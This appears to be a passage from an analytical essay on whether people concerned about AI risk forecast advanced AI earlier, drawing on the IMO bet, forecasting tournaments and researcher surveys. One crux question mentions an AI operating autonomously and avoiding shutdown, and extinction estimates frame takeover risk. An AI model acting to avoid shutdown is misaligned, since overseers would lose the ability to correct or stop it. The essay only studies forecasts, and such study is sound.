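| AI experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |

Yudkowsky did best, but all of these scores are bad. Someone who knew nothing about AI or mathematics and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

The 2021 Metaculus forecast's score depends heavily on the question's conditions. If a gold medal by any AI counts, its 8% scores 0.846, the same as Christiano's. But the question required an open-source model, and neither winning model was open-source, so on the literal wording the event hadn't happened and the forecast scores 0.006.

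A single event also can't show whether a low probability was wrong. Christiano gave an AI gold an 8% chance, and events with that probability still happen about one time in twelve. Yudkowsky's better score doesn't show that he understood the subject better, since he had spent less time on the question and had started by doubling someone else's number.

Many bets like this one would be needed to show which of the two men forecasts better. Suppose that events of this kind happen 16% of the time. Yudkowsky then gains 1 bit of evidence in 16% of the bets and loses 0.13 bits in the other 84%, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits per bet. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in his favour takes about 4.3 bits, or nearly 90 independent bets.

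Yudkowsky chose this event because the existing forecast seemed wrong to him, and Christiano later gave that as one reason his own forecast had done badly. Christiano thought he had also overestimated how hard tasks were in a field he knew well, and that looking at old problems had only partly corrected this. By his account, public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which is fast but not astonishing.

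The superforecasters missed in the same direction on other questions, which is better evidence that they were too cautious. The tournament also asked about three language model tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across those three results and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's advisers on AI, ran a separate forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin there too, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

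But superforecasters were about as accurate as the specialists over all 38 tournament questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose fears are justified.

### Were the advocates earlier this time?

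Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold by 2025, about twice the AI experts' probability and seven times the superforecasters'. He had earlier bet against the speed of AlphaGo's progress in Go. He still thought gold by 2025 was unlikely, and his 16% is compatible with a median date of either 2030 or 2045.

Christiano's forecast was almost the same as the AI experts' and closer to the superforecasters' than to Yudkowsky's. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet with Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute and another member of the advocates' circle, who bet against a gold. He didn't necessarily think a gold was unlikely, since the odds could have made the bet attractive anyway.

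Christiano had also written in advance how a gold medal would change his views on larger questions. He gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and thought a gold might raise this to about 40%. He expected his probability of a sudden takeoff, the main subject of his argument with Yudkowsky, to rise from 30% to 50%. But he described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He had thought the most likely route to gold was a fairly traditional theorem prover in a year with easy problems, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. Language models won the gold, but the problem they failed to solve in 2025 was a hard one in combinatorics.

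## Studies that measure concern and timelines together

The superforecasters and experts who underestimated how well AI would do at the Olympiad also forecast when advanced AI would arrive and whether AI would wipe out humanity. Asking the same people both questions is the most direct way to find out whether those who worry about AI expect it sooner. Few researchers have done this, and their main results compare groups rather than individuals.

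### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to Hadshar, participants spent four months making forecasts, discussing them in teams and revising them. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued reasons. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

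"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it
- answer questions competently across many expert fields
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

The organisers also asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The table gives each group's median forecast. The extinction figures come from Grace and colleagues, who compared them with their own survey.

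| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts were more worried and expected advanced AI 14 years sooner, but only nine of them gave a date and only five answered the question about Bostrom. A survey after the tournament asked more people, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts, about AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour. The AI experts gave this a 20% chance by 2070 and the superforecasters 13%, a fairly small difference in the same direction.

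The specialists in existential risk, who are the closest match to the early advocates, were the most worried, with a median estimate of 4.75% for the chance of extinction. But Hadshar combines their dates with those of the other experts, and the median date for all experts was also 2046.

Different dates explain little of the difference in worry. Suppose AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI exists by then. The chance of extinction is then the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance that AGI leads to extinction:

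- Superforecasters: 74.8% × 0.5% ≈ 0.38%
- AI experts: 87% × 3.4% ≈ 3%

The AI experts' estimate of the risk was about eight times as high, but the probability they gave to AGI by 2100 was only 1.16 times as high. Most of the gap therefore comes from different views of what AGI would do. This is a rough calculation, because different numbers of people answered each question and AGI that arrives earlier has longer to do harm. If we use the probabilities of AGI by 2050 instead, timing accounts for a factor of 2.2, leaving a factor of about 3.5 that timing doesn't explain.

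### Eleven concerned people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration". The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists.

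Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but hardly anyone changed their mind because of them. The sceptics' median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

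Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Timing therefore mattered, but three of the four sources concern what happens once AI is very capable.

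The two sides were much closer about the long run. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This suggests that many sceptics expected dangerous AI eventually but not in this century. Some of the agreement must come from the wider range of harms, though, since the estimates for 2100 covered only extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

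Different expectations about progress over the next few years explained much less of the disagreement. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could operate autonomously and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

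The concerned participants came from a network close to the early advocates, so their earlier dates support the common claim that the advocates expected human-level AI sooner. But the organisers picked people from the two extremes of opinion about risk, which makes any link between concern and timelines look stronger than it is among people in general. Nearly all the sceptics were also superforecasters, so their later dates may reflect habits they learned as forecasters.

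A shared cause could also produce the link between concern and timelines. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Someone who assumes this will expect AI later and also doubt that it could wipe out humanity within decades, even if neither belief influences the other.

### A survey about reasons for disagreement

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. It defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The experts fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control.

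Field reports that the "tool" camp preferred "shorter AGI timelines", but he had asked when people *should* build AGI, not when they expected it. People who think AI is safe naturally want it sooner, regardless of when they think it will come.

Two of his other questions are more useful. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
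|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The statement about distance combines a date with a judgement about whether to worry, so someone could reject it without expecting AGI soon. The statement about existing methods is a better indirect measure of timelines because it doesn't mention worry. Safety researchers agreed with it more than the other groups did, which probably means they expected AGI sooner.

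However, probably only seven safety researchers answered these questions, since every average Field gives for them is a multiple of 1/7 (13/7 rounds to 1.86, for example). Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study.

### The large surveys since 2022

The AI Impacts surveys covered both timelines and risk, and with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, they are large enough to test whether the two are related. But Grace and colleagues do not break down the predicted dates for HLMI, the all-tasks milestone, by how worried respondents were.

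Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI gave a median chance of 9% that it would cause extinction or something similarly bad, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Thinking about AI may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more.

Another table in the paper seems to show a much larger effect, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the median in the next table for people who had thought more is only 5%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because if 71% gave more than 10%, the median would also be above 10%.

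The best hint about timelines comes from comparing regions. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they gave extinction a median chance of 10%, twice the figure for the North American and European groups. On a separate question about HLMI's overall effects, all three groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 5%, and the Asian group gave extremely good outcomes a higher chance than the other two did. People who expected AI sooner may simply have expected it to matter more. Comparisons between regions also can't show whether the worried people within each region expected AI sooner.

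If expecting AI sooner makes people worry, concern should also rise from one survey to the next when timelines shorten, and fall when they lengthen. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | At least 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes | Wanted safety research to have higher priority |
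|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | – | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 48% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 38% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | – | – |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks hardly moved, but many more of them wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years earlier, while fewer researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a substantial chance. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the new venues don't explain the change.

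Between 2023 and 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 5% to 10% on the survey's general question. Over the whole period, though, concern and timelines were only weakly related.

The 2024 survey had a 10% response rate, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the invitation list was drawn. If those researchers expect AI earlier than academics do, 2042 is later than the whole field's estimate would be.

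### Where the groups stand now

The Forecasting Research Institute put newer questions to a standing panel of experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms strong professionals (the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date under the same assumption was 2047.

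In 2022 the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but in this panel they expected AGI three years sooner than the experts. They were also somewhat more optimistic, with 70% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. These figures don't show much about how worried each group was about catastrophe, since someone can expect AI to do good on balance and still see a serious risk.

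Forecasts by readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum have shifted further. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, an EA Forum poll that users were citing by December 2025, gives a median of 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts, and between 2038 and 2039 for the Singularity. It compares these with LessWrong readers' medians of 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the Singularity, apparently from that site's 2023 survey. The poll's organiser suspected that people working on AI had been more likely to vote and that the wider membership would give later dates.

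| Group | When asked | Event | Median or combined 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers | Apparently 2023 | AGI | 2030 |
| EA Forum users | By December 2025 | AI does the intellectual tasks of human experts | 2035 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2047 |
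| Experts on the same panel | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, other wording | December 2024 | AI can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

### Why subtracting these dates is misleading

It is tempting to subtract 2035 from 2050 and conclude that effective altruists expect AGI 15 years sooner than experts do. But the panel's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% × 75%). The 50% date would then be around 2057, which widens the gap to 22 years without anyone changing their mind. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

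The forecasts also concern different events. HLMI includes physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, which the panel's definition of AGI leaves out. The panel had to judge when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which could be years after the system was built. The AI Impacts surveys ask when something becomes feasible, even if nobody has put it to use. These differences don't all shift the dates in the same direction, so no simple correction will remove them.

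Under a looser definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll was small and there is no reason to think its respondents were typical, but nobody could say that HLMI, as the AI Impacts surveys define it, already exists.

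The same people can also give very different dates when the question changes, as the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament and the survey after it.

The method of analysis adds still more uncertainty. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey, combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations and taking the median of the respondents' probability curves instead of the mean. These changes moved the 50% date from the widely reported 2047 to 2073. He was unsure that the median was the better choice, and recommended giving a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range hides a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

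Worried people may also care about a date other than the arrival of HLMI. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey argued that AI could kill everyone before machines could do every task or every job. Someone who believes this might give a late date for HLMI and still expect disaster soon.

Some comparisons hold despite these problems. LessWrong readers put the Singularity in 2040, seven years before the date given for HLMI by researchers surveyed the same year. People usually think of the Singularity as the later event, so different definitions are unlikely to explain the readers' earlier date. In 2014, LessWrong readers had put the Singularity in 2090, long after most surveyed researchers expected human-level AI.

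### Can present-day results say anything about 2000 to 2015?

A link between worry and early dates today would be weak evidence about the early advocates, because the group of worried people has changed. Suppose 100 people worried about AI in 2010, and their median date for human-level AI was 2060. After 2022, another 900 people become worried because chatbots impress them, and nearly all of them expect human-level AI by 2040. A survey of all 1,000 would find that most worried people expect it by 2040, even if none of the original 100 had changed their dates.

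The LessWrong figures fit this pattern, but they don't separate the effect of new readers on the 50-year shift from that of old readers changing their minds. Either way, assuming that the current medians also held in 2014 would give the wrong answer for the one group whose past forecasts are well documented.

Other researchers' forecasts have shifted too, which changes what counts as early. In 2013, a forecast of human-level AI by 2045 was five years earlier than the most-cited researchers' median. It is now three years later than the researchers' combined date for HLMI, although the newer definition is harder to meet.

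Concern has also spread to people who don't expect AI soon. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when all occupations would be automated, and half of them thought it would take at least 70 years to reach a 50% chance. About 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The organisers assigned questions at random, so that percentage should be about the same in the group asked about occupations. If so, at least about 8% of the group held both views (58% + 50% − 100%), and the share would be about 29% if the two views were unrelated.

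These changes could distort the link between concern and timelines in opposite directions. New members who joined because of recent progress would make it stronger than it was in 2005, while the spread of concern among people who expect human-level AI later would make it weaker. Nobody has measured either effect, so we couldn't adjust even a precise correlation from 2026 to estimate the earlier one. Small polls from the time, such as FHI's in 2011, are better evidence about the early advocates than much larger surveys today.
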